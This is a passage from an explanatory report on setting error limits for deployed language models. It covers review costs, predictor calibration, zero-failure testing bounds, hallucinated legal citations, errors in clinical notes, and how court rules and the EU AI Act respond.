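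Real reviewers miss some errors. If they catch a share c, reviewing costs R + (1 − c)pC, and the limit becomes R/(cC). With c = 0.8, it rises from 2% to 2.5%, because a less reliable review is worth less. A third option is to have a person do the task from scratch. If that costs 6, including the cost of the person's own mistakes, it beats reviewing the model's answer once p exceeds 20%:

| Predicted chance of error | Cheapest option | Expected cost |
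|---|---|---|
| Under 2.5% | Accept the model's answer | 100p |
| 2.5% to 20% | Have a person review it | 2 + 20p |
| Over 20% | Have a person do the task | 6 |

Pacchiardi and colleagues considered scoring assessors by cost in this way, but such scores are awkward for a standard benchmark because costs differ between applications. A company deciding where to deploy a model only needs to know its own costs.

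### What tested predictors can deliver

If every accepted answer has less than a 2% chance of error, their overall error rate should also stay below 2%. In PredictaBoard, the predictably valid region was close to zero at error limits under 5%, so a company following the cost rule would have sent nearly every question to a person.

The best model in that test was right only 75% of the time. More answers can be accepted from a more accurate model, and the table shows how many. It assumes that the predictor is perfectly calibrated, that its scores for successes and failures form two bell curves of equal width, and that reviewers catch every error in the answers they check. The three AUROCs are roughly those of PredictaBoard's best assessors, of assessors that use demand ratings on new benchmarks, and of the same demand-based assessors on familiar tasks.

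| AUROC | Accepted at a 2% limit, model 75% accurate | Accepted at a 2% limit, model 95% accurate | Average cost per question, model 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.03% | 18% | 1.90 |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 29% | 1.77 |
| 0.84 | 8% | 49% | 1.44 |

With the 95% accurate model, reviewing every answer costs 2 per question, and accepting every answer without review costs 5. Using a predictor with an AUROC of 0.75 to choose which answers to review costs only about 11% less than reviewing every answer. That saving may be worthwhile for a large business, but a person would still review most answers.

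Perfect calibration is an optimistic assumption. On new benchmarks, the calibration error of the demand-based assessors averaged 4 percentage points, twice the 2% limit, so an answer rated at 1% risk could easily have a real risk above 2%. The company can only measure the real risk by marking a sample of the answers it would have accepted.

### How much testing a low limit needs

If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

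$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the true rate were any higher, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. So 150 clean trials support a limit of 2%, 300 support 1%, and 3,000 support 0.1%. Each failure makes the test longer:

| Failures found | Upper bound | Trials needed for 1% | Trials needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 | 3,000 |
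| 1 | 4.7/n | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1,050 | 10,500 |

The company has to choose the number of trials beforehand, because the 95% bound no longer holds if it keeps testing until the result looks good. It also can't fix the prompt after a failure and count a rerun of the same 300 questions as clean, since the fix may work only for those questions.

A model must also be much better than the limit to be likely to pass. If its true error rate is 0.5%, it meets a 1% limit but has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure.

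Asking 30 questions ten times each, even with different wording, doesn't give 300 independent trials, because a model that fails a question once will often fail it again. Someone also has to mark the answers, which takes 250 hours for 3,000 answers at five minutes each.

### When the bound stops applying

The bound applies to the particular model, instructions and users in the trials. Changing any of these can change the error rate, and the old trials don't measure the size of that change.

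A change of users is the easiest to overlook, because nothing in the system looks different. Suppose a model fails on 0.5% of routine questions and 10% of unusual ones. If one question in ten is unusual, the overall failure rate is 1.45%. If a new group of customers raises that share to half, the rate rises to 5.25%, even though the model hasn't changed.

Prompts can matter even more. With a short prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car wash question correctly 100 times out of 100, which supports an upper bound of 3% on its failure rate. That bound did not hold for the longer prompts, where the model usually failed.

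Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, cites evidence that a new model version can bring back errors in behavior that had been stable. Vinay also warns that companies trying to save money may shorten inputs or fall back on a weaker model, which lowers accuracy without triggering an alert. A company should repeat the test after each known change and keep grading a random sample of accepted answers, including those the assessor rates as safest, because unannounced changes will show up only in that sample.

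### Four ways to limit the damage

| Option | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict use to a tested region | Questions are narrow and easy to recognize | Users ask about other things |
| Send doubtful cases to a person | Reviewers are available and the predictor ranks well | Errors that look safe get through |
| Require sources | A reliable record exists to check against | A real source may not support the claim |
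| Do not deploy | An error does lasting harm before anyone can check | Whoever does the work instead also makes mistakes |

A company can combine these options. A bank might let a model answer questions about opening hours by itself, pass anything about a disputed payment to an employee, and not use the model for loan decisions. Restricting use is the only option that makes the model easier to test, because 300 questions cover a narrow topic much better than a broad one. The company still needs a way to recognize questions outside the permitted area. A simple topic filter may do this more reliably than an assessor that estimates the risk of every question.

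### Court filings with invented citations

The best-documented example of skipping the review comes from the courts. In 2023, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT for research in an injury claim against the airline Avianca. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, their filing cited at least six court decisions that don't exist. When the court and the opposing lawyers questioned the citations, the two who had filed them submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the fake decisions instead of correcting the record.

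Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025 to find out whether such cases were a problem. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). There were 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, which fits Queen and Zou's finding that the best models now rarely invent a citation.

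The decline is probably real but smaller than it looks, because Charlotin is still adding cases from recent months. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, recorded 2,184 cases in the database on 12 October. The database then grew by 150 in six weeks. At most 117 of those can be decisions from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 were older decisions that Charlotin had only just added.

None of these figures is an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings involved AI or how many fakes went unnoticed. Charlotin counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, plus a few where AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. Coverage also depends on how easy it is to access a country's court records. The United States accounted for 1,492 of the cases in October, while *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had reached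 100 suspected and confirmed cases by the end of that month.

The cost rule shows why lawyers should check citations anyway. Suppose looking up a citation takes five minutes, or $25 of a lawyer's time. Vaquill found a median payment of $3,000 among the US cases in which a lawyer had to pay something. Dividing 25 by 3,000 gives a limit of about 0.8% per citation. But the payment is often the smaller part of the penalty. In June 2026, a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. If a fake citation costs $50,000 in all, the limit is 0.05%, and showing that a model meets it would take 6,000 trials without a fake citation. Checking the citations in each filing is much cheaper than running these trials, which would take 500 hours at five minutes per lookup and would have to be repeated for each new model version.

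A lawyer who considers only the risk to themselves may check a model's citations too little, because fabricated cases also harm other people. Opponents have to search for cases that don't exist, and a judge may rely on one. Charlotin lists both a lawyer and a judge as users of AI in a California case from May 2026, and the appeal court reversed the judgment.

Courts have responded by making review compulsory, whatever the predicted risk:

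- **Florida.** Since 15 June 2026, anyone who signs a filing, lawyer or not, vouches that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The Florida Supreme Court's *In re* (2026) applies this to every filing, with or without AI, and stops local courts from adding their own rules on disclosing AI use. Penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.
- **Connecticut.** Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that filers must independently verify citations, authorities and evidence produced by AI. Those who don't could lose the case.
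- **The federal appeals court in Denver.** Filers will have to certify that a human has verified every cited authority and quotation. From the start of 2027, the court can strike a document, dismiss an appeal or impose a fine, according to Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*.

The federal appeals court in New Orleans considered requiring a certificate for AI use and decided against it. US lawyers already had to answer for what they sign, so other courts' new rules probably matter most for people without a lawyer, who accounted for 885 of the 1,492 US cases in October. Many of them may not know that a chatbot can invent a case, and may not subscribe to a legal database. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the nonprofit Free Law Project that let anyone compare an AI's work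 with court records.

The output of specialist tools that retrieve real documents still needs review. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools of this kind hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. The tools may have improved since, but those rates were at least 20 times the 0.8% limit. Looking up the case name would also miss some errors. The database has separate categories for false quotations and for real cases that a filing misrepresents, and a reviewer has to read the decision to find these.

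### Medical notes

A doctor's notes can't be checked against a public record. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025), clinicians checked 450 notes that a language model had written from transcripts of consultations. Of 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained something the transcript didn't support. The clinicians rated 84 of these as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The rate for omitted information was 3.45%.

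Doctors sign whole notes, so a clinic that allows errors in 2% of notes can't rely on a per-sentence error rate of 1.47%. The notes averaged 29 sentences, and the 450 notes contained 84 major errors. If no note had more than one, 19% of the notes contained a major error. That share would have to fall about tenfold before the clinic could stop reviewing each note.

The figures are averages over 18 setups, some of which the researchers were still improving. With better prompts, the rate of major errors fell below the rates earlier studies had reported for notes written by people. This is encouraging, but several of the researchers worked for a company that sells such a tool, and comparing error rates across studies is weaker evidence than comparing notes on the same consultations.

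The doctor can realistically review the note, having been in the room and being able to read it while the conversation is fresh. Omissions are the bigger worry because a missing allergy is harder to notice than an invented symptom that appears on the page.

### What the rules ask

The EU's AI Act takes an approach similar to this section's but sets no numbers. For high-risk systems, Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout the system's life. In the instructions for use, providers must state the system's accuracy and how they measured it. Article 13 also requires them to describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Other articles require human oversight by people who understand the system's limits and the tendency to trust its output too much.

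These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, and Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the present dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Examples | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | Hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a product that EU safety law already covers | Medical devices, machinery | 2 August 2028 |

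The examples come from the National Law Review. The delay is partly meant to give the EU's standards bodies time to specify how providers can comply. Until they do, each provider has to decide for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means, and the cost rule is one defensible way to decide. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only postpones the problem.

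A lawyer's drafting assistant would mostly be exempt from these duties anyway, because the high-risk list covers tools that help judges research and interpret the law but not tools that help lawyers. The court rules therefore do more than the AI Act to address the main example of harm from invented facts.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 concludes that current techniques can reduce failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require. It also warns that tests before release don't reliably predict how a system will behave in use. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the report. Many governments back it, but it has no legal force.

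### Should unpredictable failures rule out high-stakes use?

Some people conclude that a model whose failures nobody can foresee should not be used in medicine, law or other fields where a mistake can ruin a life. Safety in such settings normally depends on knowing the conditions under which a system works. Pacchiardi and colleagues start from this premise and add that very low error limits are crucial where a failure could be catastrophic. They call for better assessors rather than a ban, but warn that an assessor may make people trust a system too much, because they can mistake a safer system for a safe one.

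The opposing view is that people fail unpredictably too. Hospitals and law firms cope through second opinions, supervision and insurance, without knowing which of their employees' decisions will be wrong. Charlotin, who has probably seen more fake citations than anyone, takes roughly this position. In Ochsner's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, he calls AI a positive for the legal profession despite its immaturity, and he told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) also raised the possibility that the 719 cases then known were a tiny fraction of US litigation. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because most lawsuits may not have involved AI and some fakes go undetected.

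Much of the disagreement is about what share of errors reviewers catch. Suppose a person working alone makes a serious error in 2% of cases, while a model does so in 5%. If a reviewer catches 80% of the model's errors, serious errors remain in 1% of cases, and the reviewed model is safer than the person. If the reviewer catches only half, they remain in 2.5%, and the person is safer. Reviewers may well catch a smaller share as models improve, because it is hard to stay alert when nearly every answer is right.

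Human review can miss most errors. Peer review removed only about 15% of the fabricated references in the bioRxiv preprints that Zhao and colleagues tracked. Those reviewers had no duty to look up each reference, though, and a lawyer who looks up every cited case should find nearly all the invented ones. Both count as human review, so a company that relies on it should measure how many errors its reviewers catch, for example by planting known errors in the output.

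A stronger reason for caution is that everyone who relies on the same model may get the same wrong answer, as with the car wash question. Two hospitals could then make the same mistake on the same day.

Checking can make the model acceptable for citations, and probably for medical notes that the treating doctor reads, even though its failures are unpredictable. The case for a ban is much stronger where the model's output takes effect before anyone can review it, as when an agent changes a patient's dose by itself. Because no reviewer can catch the failures that a weak predictor misses, the model would have to meet the limit on its own, over thousands of trials under the conditions in which people will use it.
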